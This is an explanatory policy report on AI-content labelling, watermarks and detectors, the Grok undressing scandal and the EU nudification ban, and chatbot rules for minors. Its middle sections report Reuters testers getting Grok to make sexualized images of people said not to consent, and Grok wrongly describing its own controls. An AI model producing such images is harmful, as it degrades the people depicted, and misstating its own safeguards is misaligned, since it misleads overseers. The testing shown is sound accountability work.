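Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, has twice audited how platforms handle AI-generated files. In autumn 2025 it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label files from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described their labelling as a work in progress.

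In March 2026 Indicator repeated its test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the rounds used different files.

Much of the failure came from mismatched formats. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta records a picture's AI origin in an older metadata field, while Google and OpenAI use different versions of the newer C2PA format. Each platform's software reads only some of these.

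| Platform | OpenAI files | Google files | Meta files | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Labelled | Labelled | Missed | Reads only C2PA |
| Pinterest | Labelled | Missed | Labelled | Reads the older field and OpenAI's simpler version of C2PA |
| Instagram | Missed | Missed | Some images labelled | Reads only the older field |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed files from one of three companies, which fits their scores of two-thirds. This kind of problem is easy to fix. The IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both formats, and its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms could adopt C2PA tomorrow if they had the will.

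David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, took the audit as confirmation that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". His criticism is fair to Instagram, which wasn't reading the C2PA format even though its owner helps to run the C2PA coalition, but too harsh on LinkedIn, which labelled everything from Google and OpenAI before the new laws took effect. After the first audit, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI more usefully asked companies to name the specific technical obstacles instead of using complexity "as a shield for inaction".

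Indicator's files came from mainstream generators, so a platform will probably do worse with fakes from people who chose a tool that doesn't mark its output. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes an example. Two days into the war of June 2025, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, supposedly in the Israeli city of Haifa. It was viewed by more than 700,000 people. Six users reported it, and Meta's software sent it to outside fact-checkers, but nobody reviewed it.

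Meta could automatically label only still images. For video, it relied on users to declare that they had used AI, and the people running this page did not. Its staff can also add a "High Risk AI" label by hand, but they didn't examine the video until the Board took up the case, and by then they thought too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied the label, and called self-declaration and occasional staff review inadequate for the scale of AI content.

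The video eventually disappeared after the Board's questions led Meta to investigate the page and disable three accounts for inauthenticity and artificially boosting engagement. The Board suggested that enforcing those rules earlier could have prevented the harm, whereas measures aimed at individual posts often fail. In this case, a rule against fake accounts did more than the labelling system, but only after most of the audience had seen the video.

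### What labels do to viewers

The Washington Post reported that Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. But viewers need to know whether content is misleading, and an AI label is a poor guide to that.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When a headline was labeled as AI-generated, people rated it as less accurate and were less willing to share it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label, and it was no smaller for true headlines than for false ones. Readers seem to have assumed that a machine had written the article with no human involved. A newspaper that honestly labels a reliable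 AI-assisted story therefore loses some credibility, which gives it a reason not to label.

Labels seem to do less against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the argument was about equally persuasive in all three groups. This isn't necessarily a failure, since an argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. But it means labels offer little protection against a campaign that floods the internet with persuasive text.

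A fake video can influence people even when they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake of a person confessing to wrongdoing. A specific warning reduced the video's influence, but many people who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

Partial labelling can also mislead people about unlabelled posts. Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) called this the implied truth effect. When they attached warnings to some false headlines, participants rated the other false headlines as more accurate than they would have if there had been no warnings at all. They studied fact-checkers' warnings, not AI labels, but the same logic applies. If Instagram labels 14% of AI pictures, users who have learned to look for the label may assume the other 86% are real. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some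 true headlines as verified. Signed metadata from cameras could serve the same purpose for photographs if platforms kept it and showed it.

When Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) gave voters a general warning about deepfakes before showing them political videos, the voters became no better at spotting fakes but more likely to dismiss real videos. Politicians can exploit such doubts by claiming that real recordings are AI-generated, an advantage that legal scholars call the liar's dividend. A missing watermark can't settle whether a recording is real. In early 2026, during protests in Iran and the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, the Oversight Board saw people pass off fakes as real and dismiss real footage as fake.

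### Detectors and the case for watermarks

The case for watermarks is strongest when a trained person checks a suspicious file. In *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) reports that fact-checkers frequently use SynthID and treat a match as a very strong sign that someone used AI. Even if other fakes carry no watermark, a journalist who gets a match on a viral picture can publish a correction within minutes, without having to argue about details such as shadows and fingers.

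More files now carry a watermark or label. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its pictures in May 2026 and to its audio in July, alongside signed metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) argues that the two methods cover each other's weaknesses. Rivals sharing a technique is progress. Indicator reports that companies have applied billions of machine-readable marks. But that number can grow while the share of fakes with a mark falls, so it is a poor guide to whether a viewer will get a warning.

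Companies that share a watermark still run separate detectors. Google's detector in Gemini recognises only content from Google's tools, and OpenAI's website recognises only content from OpenAI's. Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, use their own systems. Someone who doesn't know where a suspicious picture came from therefore has to try one website after another. OpenAI's tool doesn't accept video, so some journalists submit screenshots from the clip, which may not work. When the tool finds nothing, it correctly reports the result as inconclusive, but the journalist still doesn't know whether the material is AI-generated.

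Faulty software can also produce wrong answers from a sound watermark. In July 2026, Schenk uploaded a real photograph and an AI-generated picture to the same Gemini chat and asked about each. Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second. This happened in all four chats Schenk tried, with photos and videos in either order, and led Gemini to misidentify a real video as AI-generated and an AI-generated one as clean. Google fixed the error by 16 July, after Lead Stories reported it. If the detector had been closed to the public, nobody outside Google could have noticed the error.

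That August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors at 13 companies with enough users to fall under California's new law, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and the voice generator ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. The auditors ran 243 tests. Only one company had a detector that recognised every picture from its own generator. This was an easier test than Reuters set for Meta with its cropped pictures.

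### Text watermarks in daily use

Google was watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot by 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed in the second half of 2026. By late 2026 Anthropic had extended its watermark from new Claude models to most of its older ones, though several of the older ones may not produce a reliable mark if a developer changes the settings that control how random the word choices are. In October OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. OpenAI is switching it on only for users in the EU, but business customers elsewhere can choose to use it. An essay that a student in Ohio generates with ChatGPT will therefore usually have no watermark, while one generated with Claude would have one.

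*Watermark for LLM-Generated Text* (Schneier, 2024) described Google's method as detectable in texts of only 200 tokens, the length at which the European code starts to require a watermark. In OpenAI's own tests, a detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked texts by mistake caught about 80% of watermarked psychology passages of 200 tokens and about 95% of those of 400 tokens, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Detection was substantially less reliable for mathematical passages. Editing reduced detection the most, to 17% after 25% of the words were changed.

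Suppose a university checks 1,000 psychology essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 100 with a watermark and students wrote 900. The number of ChatGPT essays the detector catches will depend on their length and how much they were edited, but it will wrongly flag about nine of the students' essays regardless.

| ChatGPT's essays | Correctly flagged | Students wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
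|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens, unedited | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 200 tokens, unedited | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| A quarter of the words changed | 17 | 9 | 35% |

A teacher who treats every flag as proof would accuse nine honest students and still miss most of the students who cheated and then edited their essays. The university could require a stronger match before acting, which would clear most of the nine but miss more cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) reports that OpenAI was worried about using an earlier watermark on large volumes of text, where even a low error rate produces many mistakes.

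These are a company's figures for its own product, and outsiders have had little chance to check them. OpenAI opened its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed marks and false alarms. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and schools. Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way in November to test a text for Claude's watermark.

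A good argument for keeping text detectors closed is that anyone with unlimited access could keep rewording a passage until the detector no longer matched it. But a watermark doesn't help most people who read a suspicious review or a politician's statement if they can't check for it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and presents the company's version as a response to the EU AI Act. OpenAI also plans to open-source the technology, which would let researchers test the method but not check whether a particular text came from ChatGPT.

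### Classifiers that judge by style

Schools and publishers often use classifiers such as Pangram. A classifier is trained on many examples of AI and human prose, and it estimates which kind a text is from how the two tend to differ. Because it needs no watermark or key, it works on text from any company's model, including open models that never mark their output, and anyone can buy access.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of these classifiers in June 2026. It first used 495 human-written passages from before 2022, by 99 authors, of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. Epoch then had three leading models write 297 passages from short instructions, and each classifier missed at most two. When the models first read five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, the classifiers missed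 between 10% and 18% of the passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

These results look better than OpenAI's figures for textGrain, but Epoch used longer passages and did not test what happens when a person edits them. A classifier can wrongly flag the work of a person who writes in a machine-like style, and will tend to flag that person again, whereas a watermark's false alarms don't depend on how the person writes. Classifiers also need retraining as models improve, while a watermark detector works as long as the developer keeps using the same key.

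Similar classifiers exist for video. Nvidia released one for newsrooms in summer 2026 that looks for statistical traces of AI generation and doesn't depend on a watermark. The EBU had mixed results with a demonstration version.

### Before and after August 2026

The new European and Californian laws produced some visible changes, including the text watermarks from Anthropic and OpenAI. Indicator found that some companies committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect. Meta and TikTok released public detectors that summer. OpenAI released its image detector in May, before either law applied, so it may have been preparing for the laws, acting out of commercial interest, or both.

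It is much harder to say whether viewers are better informed. Both of Indicator's platform audits came before August. The rules that began that month mainly bind the companies that generate content, and California's requirement that platforms show provenance data starts in 2027, so Instagram could still show no label on content from a generator that fully complies. Systems already on the European market also had until 2 December to add marks, so the missing detectors in August were a more obvious problem under California's law than under the EU's.

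The figures from before and after the law measure different things. In 2025, 19 of 50 generators of all sizes had some kind of mark. In August 2026, six of 13 large companies had a public detector. A company can have a mark without a detector, so comparing the two figures can't show whether marking became more or less common. Running the 2025 test again on the same 50 generators would show what the law had changed. Any regulator could do this, because Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their software.

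### Harms that a perfect label would leave

If every generator marked every file, no edit removed the mark and every platform displayed it, labels would help most with harms like that of the Haifa video, where strangers see a fake on a large platform and would think differently if they knew it was fake. They would help much less with fraud. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. Labels in a social media feed wouldn't have warned the employee. Video-call software could in principle check for watermarks, but in practice the criminals would choose a generator that doesn't add them.

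Sexual images made without a person's consent are a harder case still, because they do harm even when nobody is deceived. When classmates share a fake nude picture of a teenager, they may all know it is fake, in which case a label wouldn't help. Investigators could use a watermark to identify the company whose system made the picture, but not the person who asked for it, and by then the classmates would already have seen it.

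## Sexualized images: Grok's filters, national blocks and the EU ban

In late December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, added a tool for editing pictures with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Many people used it to undress women in photographs. They replied to a woman's photograph with a request to change her clothes, and Grok posted the result publicly, where she and her followers could see it. Within a month, X had put the tool behind a paywall and announced filters, and three governments had blocked Grok. In December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make nude or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. It exempts general image tools with good enough safeguards.

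Grok could already produce adult content. xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" the previous summer, according to *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, a Euronews report by Desmarais. The new tool made that capability easy to use on strangers' photographs.

The New York Times estimated that Grok posted about 4.4 million images on X in nine days around the new year, at least 1.8 million of them sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days from a random sample of 20,000. It counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized and did not look at users' requests, so its total includes an unknown number of images of invented people and of users who had edited pictures of themselves.

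The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to depict children, a figure cited by AI CERTs, a training company. That estimate is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so the true number could be several thousand higher or lower. It is also hard to judge a person's age from a picture.

### A paywall, then filters

On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation and editing through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Subscribers give X a name and card details, which may deter some abusers. But the Grok app and website remained free. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, said the change insulted victims by turning the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

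X announced stricter measures on 14 January. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X would also stop users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal, but it did not name those places.

Geographic blocks like this usually rely on a user's internet address, which people can disguise with a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another country. The blocks are also based on the user's location, so a man in a country without such a law could still undress a photograph of a woman in a country that has one.

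### Three governments block Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, and complained that the companies, in their replies, relied mainly on users to report abuse. It said the block would last until effective safeguards were in place. The Philippines ordered a block just after X announced the filters.

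| Country | Blocked | Restored | What the company offered | What the government said it would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | A letter describing steps to improve the service and prevent misuse | Block Grok again if it found further violations |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Confirmation that it had added safety measures | Keep monitoring |
| Philippines | Mid-January | By 23 January | A commitment to remove the image-manipulation tools that had raised fears for children | Keep monitoring |

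These are clear cases of displacement, because each government lifted a restriction and gave the company's safeguards as the reason. The blocks may also have helped bring about the safeguards. X announced its filters three days after Malaysia acted, but Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation during those three days, and California's attorney general opened one on the day of the announcement, so it is impossible to say which of these actions persuaded the company.

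The conditions the governments announced included no figure that an outsider could check, such as a maximum share of abusive requests that Grok could fulfil. In their announcements, the governments relied on the company's assurances and did not report testing the filters themselves. None of the three countries appears to have blocked Grok again.

### What testers found after the filters

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating pictures. They told Grok that the people shown had not consented. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Reuters report carried by the Irish Examiner, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable,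 and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade them.

Reuters tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). That rate was 15 percentage points lower than in the first round, which may reflect an improvement, but with so few requests the difference could also be due to chance. Across both rounds, Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times. Other failures to comply included error messages, no response and pictures of different people, so Reuters could not always tell whether a filter had worked.

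The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results don't show how well Grok's filters handled the most extreme requests. The reporters were also deliberately testing the limits, and ordinary users' requests could give a different rate. But ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request. xAI's competitors were therefore already using filters that could handle these requests.

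The public posts did improve. Reuters found that Grok's account on X was no longer producing the same flood of sexualized pictures.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January. Desmarais reports that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, and that users could avoid X's restrictions by using Grok's website or Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. The finding about the website is more important than the size of the majority, because the analysis does not count how many conversations depicted real people, and sexual images of invented adults are not what led governments to act.

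| Where people used Grok | What testers found after 14 January |
|---|---|
| Public posts on X | Reuters: the earlier flood had stopped |
| The chatbot | Reuters: it complied with 82% of requests, then 67% |
| The website and Grok Imagine | AI Forensics: users could still make sexualized images of individuals |

Reuters did not report separate figures for Grok's app and website. Euronews tried one request on 20 January, and Grok refused it with a reply that users could no longer reliably generate naked or half-naked images. This was weak evidence of how well its filters worked, since a chatbot can be wrong about its own controls, and Reuters got sexualized pictures from Grok a week later.

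The filter on public posts partly reduced the harm by making it harder to humiliate a woman directly beneath her own photograph and by exposing fewer people to examples they could copy. But a user could still make the picture in the chatbot and send it to her colleagues or post it elsewhere.

Reuters finished its second round of tests four days before Indonesia restored access. Nine reporters found the gap in a few days with a few dozen requests, so a ministry could have run a similar test before accepting the company's letter. In June, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported that Grok was still generating sexualized deepfakes of famous women.

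### Britain's response

Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In serious cases, a court can also order internet providers to block a service. Ofcom told Reuters it was treating the case "as a matter of the highest priority", while following due process.

The investigation covered X but not pictures made in the separate Grok app. Ofcom explained in February that the act did not cover every chatbot. The act mainly regulates search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another. British law, like X's filters, was therefore weakest for pictures made in the Grok app.

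The government also acted against individual users. Sharing an intimate deepfake was already illegal, and in February 2026 it became a crime to create or request one without the consent of the person shown. Britain has since required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, as the United States does, according to the policy brief *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The deadline limits how long an image circulates, but someone has to find and report it first.

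Ministers had promised in December 2025 to ban nudification tools, and in January they said they would do so in a crime bill then before Parliament. They described the ban as applying to tools designed for that purpose. Such a narrow ban is easy to justify because these tools have almost no legitimate use, but it would not cover general chatbots with many other uses, including Grok, which had made the subject urgent.

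### Why the EU added a ban

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had fined X €120 million under that law the month before, but for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and denying data to researchers.

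Seck and Maier (2026) argue in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that a proper risk assessment before the launch would have foreseen what users did with Grok's editing tool. The two, who work for the digital-rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, point out that the Digital Services Act applies to Grok because Grok is built into X, but not to a separate nudification app. The AI Act required labels on deepfakes but set no firm limit on making sexual ones.

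In March, two committees of the European Parliament backed a ban that the Green group had initiated, according to Greens/EFA (2026). Negotiators reached a deal with national governments on 7 May. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, as Stanciuc reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). The vote covered a whole package of changes to the AI Act, so the margin doesn't measure support for the ban alone. The package also postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

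### What the law prohibits

The ban is in Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It prohibits marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that makes or alters realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The ban covers video and audio as well as pictures.

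Point (bb) prohibits systems that make or alter child sexual abuse material. Consent is irrelevant here, and the material can be illegal even if no real child appears in it. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an association of hotlines for reporting such material, notes an exception for activities that national law permits, such as some criminal investigations and authorised tests of AI systems. Without that exception, checking whether a filter works could be illegal.

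Read alone, these two points would ban a great many image generators, since a determined user can often get a nude picture out of a system designed for something else. Paragraph 1a therefore limits the ban on providers, the companies that offer the systems. A provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. It also breaks the law if all of these conditions hold:

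1. The system's design or abilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result.
2. Users can get that result without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent such material and correct misuse that people observe or report.

The regulation's introduction lists safeguards providers could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished pictures, detecting abusive accounts and acting on complaints. The law regulates what companies offer to the public and doesn't stop them from developing a model that is technically able to make such pictures.

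The ban applies to users only if they use a system for the purpose of making prohibited material, so an accidental result is not an offence. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI purely for personal, non-professional reasons, so Stanciuc's statement that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose is too broad. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate would normally fall under criminal law instead. Seck and Maier note that from 2027 a separate EU directive will require every member state to criminalise making such pictures and then publishing them.

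### One system inside the ban and one outside it

Suppose two companies build photo editors on the same image model. Testers send each editor 1,000 ordinary requests to undress a person in a photograph. Editor A relies on terms of use that forbid abuse, and it complies with 400 requests. Editor B's developer has trained the model to refuse, runs a second program that checks each finished picture for nudity, and suspends accounts that keep trying. Editor B complies with two requests, and its developer fixes the flaw that let them through within days of learning about it.

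Editor A falls inside the ban because anyone can foresee what users will do with it, users can get the same result repeatedly without modifying the editor, and a rule in the terms of use prevents very little. Editor B is probably outside the ban, although the underlying model could make the same pictures. If A's developer added filters as good as B's, it could legally offer its editor again.

| System | Can a company offer it in the EU? |
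|---|---|
| A site that undresses photographs of anyone | No, because that is its purpose |
| Editor A | No, because it lacks adequate safeguards |
| Editor B | Probably, as long as its safeguards keep working |
| A site for adults that reliably collects proof of their consent | Probably |
| An editor that shows real people in bikinis but never exposes intimate parts | Yes, as far as this ban is concerned |

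The last case describes many of the pictures that caused the outcry in January. While legislators were still negotiating, Seck and Maier warned that the ban would not necessarily cover many of Grok's bikini pictures, and the same is true of the final text. It excludes partially nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, so some swimwear pictures could still be illegal. The ban also excludes cartoonish pictures, medical uses with consent, and edits that don't increase nudity, such as changing the background of an existing nude photograph.

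Legislators had to limit the ban, because prohibiting every unflattering or suggestive picture would have restricted a lot of legal expression. But a picture can distress the person it depicts without showing much skin. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher quoted by Soares, gives the example of AI-generated pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some of these women may experience as a serious violation of privacy.

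### A ban with a safeguard exemption

In the cases described so far, safeguards were mostly alternatives to restrictions. The EU's nudification ban combines the two, because it applies automatically to a product whose filter isn't good enough. A company that lets its safeguards decay after the public loses interest risks losing the right to sell its system. In Southeast Asia, by contrast, a government that became dissatisfied with Grok would have had to impose a new block.

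This only works if officials can tell whether a safeguard is good enough, and critics think the standard is too vague. Seck and Maier accepted that no technical method can prevent every such picture and that some exemption is therefore necessary. But they complained that the drafts had too little detail on which measures would suffice. They wanted companies to explain how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, so that independent experts could check these claims.

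The final regulation is somewhat more precise. Its introduction says that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. A company that has never measured how well its filter works would struggle to show that it meets this standard. But the introduction to an EU law only guides its interpretation, and the word "sufficiently" leaves open how much reduction is enough.

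Editor B complied with two requests in 1,000. If people make 500,000 such requests a month, it will produce about 1,000 pictures. The law doesn't set a maximum rate or number, so a regulator could reasonably call the safeguards adequate because they stop 99.8% of attempts, or inadequate because 1,000 people a month may suffer serious harm.

Leaving out a numerical threshold has advantages. A fixed score can measure the wrong thing, as Virginia's 98% standard for facial recognition did, and companies can tune their systems to pass a known test. Referring to the state of the art also means that the standard rises as filters improve, without a new law. A regulator might apply it by comparing systems, as Reuters did. Most real cases will be closer, but if three competitors' systems refuse every request in a test and one company's system complies with two-thirds of them, that company's safeguards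 are plainly behind the state of the art, whatever the exact threshold.

The condition about technical modification is also uncertain. Someone who retrains an open model for days to remove its safeguards has clearly modified it. It is less clear whether a two-minute download of a small add-on file counts. Such tools are common on Hugging Face. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes research by AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a woman when plainly asked, and only 3% of tools had any moderation. Those seven needed no modification, so their providers would have a weak defence.

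A company that fears a fine may adopt safeguards so strict that they block medical pictures, art and lawful adult content along with abuse. Under the regulation, services intended for intimate pictures are also expected to have reliable ways to collect and prove consent. Seck and Maier warn that identity checks for this purpose could endanger the privacy of vulnerable people, including sex workers. Without a check, however, a service has only the user's word that the person in the photograph agreed.

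The burden on large companies may be small. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, told Soares that most AI providers already had such measures, so complying would cost them little. If she is right, the ban mostly affects companies that had chosen not to use common safeguards, and they are a sensible target for a legal minimum.

Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares, "This is not a strict prohibition." That is accurate for general image tools but less so for sites that exist to undress people in images without their consent. Their providers can't escape the ban by adding a filter, because it would block what the sites are for.

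### The first days of enforcement

The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, the same day as the marking deadline for older AI systems. In an audit for Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found that nine of the ten biggest nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*).

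The auditors uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten sites, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. Eight sites removed items of clothing, and six of them undressed her completely for free. The only protection was a box that users ticked to confirm that they had consent, which is very weak evidence that they did. The auditors harmed no one because the woman did not exist, but the sites had no apparent way of knowing that.

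The ten sites received over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The one site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. This suggests the ban may work best on companies that European authorities can easily act against, although one site is very little evidence. If about five-sixths of visits come from outside the EU, even a perfect European block would leave most of the sites' traffic intact, and people elsewhere could still use them to make pictures of European women.

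An audit on the first day can't show whether the ban will fail, because authorities need time to identify a site's owner, gather evidence and hear the owner's defence. But legislators had agreed on the text in May, and many national governments did not use the time to prepare. Soares reported in June that only eight of the 27 member states had named an authority to supervise AI systems, and that Italy and Denmark were among the few with national laws that let them enforce the ban. Austria still had no authority on 2 December, according to a press release by the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). Ireland's had existed for only five months.

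The division of labour between regulators makes these gaps worse. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest platforms, so it would be responsible for Grok on both counts. A small nudification site that uses somebody else's open model would usually fall to a national authority, which in some countries doesn't yet exist. The AI Office is better prepared, but the large companies it supervises mostly have filters already, while these small sites have none.

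The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky points out that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000, which it might treat as a business expense. An order to leave the market would be a greater threat, if an authority can enforce it.

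Anonymous site owners are hard to find, so regulators are also turning to the companies that bring them customers. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping nudification apps from spreading through their services. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes these as requests for information under the Digital Services Act. They are not findings of wrongdoing. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before the final version was available.

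X was not among the companies that received these requests, although it also has a problem with advertisements for nudification tools. Researchers at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, found accounts on X that offered, ranked and promoted such tools, many with names that made their purpose obvious. Even a perfect filter in Grok would not affect these accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* describes how the group reported one of their posts and was told that it did not violate X's policies.

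Shultz and colleagues recommend extending legal duties to app stores, payment companies, web hosts and the firms that register domain names. These duties would include liability for failing to prevent abuse, an idea taken from British law. They would also extend the ban to "gateway" sites, which link to a nudification tool from a page about a particular person. In October they searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that the sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in sexual deepfakes or associated them with such material. For most of these members, the evidence was a gateway page, a search result or a trace of a deleted page. Eight, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

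## Chatbots and minors: age checks and parental controls instead of bans

Italy lifted a block on a chatbot in return for safeguards almost three years before three Southeast Asian governments did the same with Grok. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. By the end of the month, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The Garante objected to how OpenAI had collected personal data for training and to the lack of any check to keep children out.

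OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after publishing clearer privacy notices, letting people object to the use of their data in training, and adding an age gate. Users in Italy had to confirm that they were over 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. The gate relied on the user's word, so it stopped only children who answered honestly. The Garante still let the service return, but told OpenAI to plan a stronger check.

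Later rulings didn't settle whether the age gate was adequate. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for telling users too little about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The summary *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* also lists a lack of age verification among the grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) says the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. Ireland's regulator had by then become the lead authority for OpenAI.

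The Garante did assess an age check in a similar case, that of Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. It had blocked Replika in February 2023, partly because of the risks to children. When it fined Luka €5 million in 2025, it found that the age check Luka had introduced in response to the block was still deficient in several respects.

### One bill signed, another vetoed

In 2025 California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. The category includes products sold as friends or romantic partners, such as Replika and Character.AI, and can include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. About half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, and 11% do so daily, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

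The proposed restriction was AB 1064, a bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, Tech Policy Press reported. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 12 in June, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1064* (2025). The Senate then narrowed it to companion chatbots and the most serious harms.

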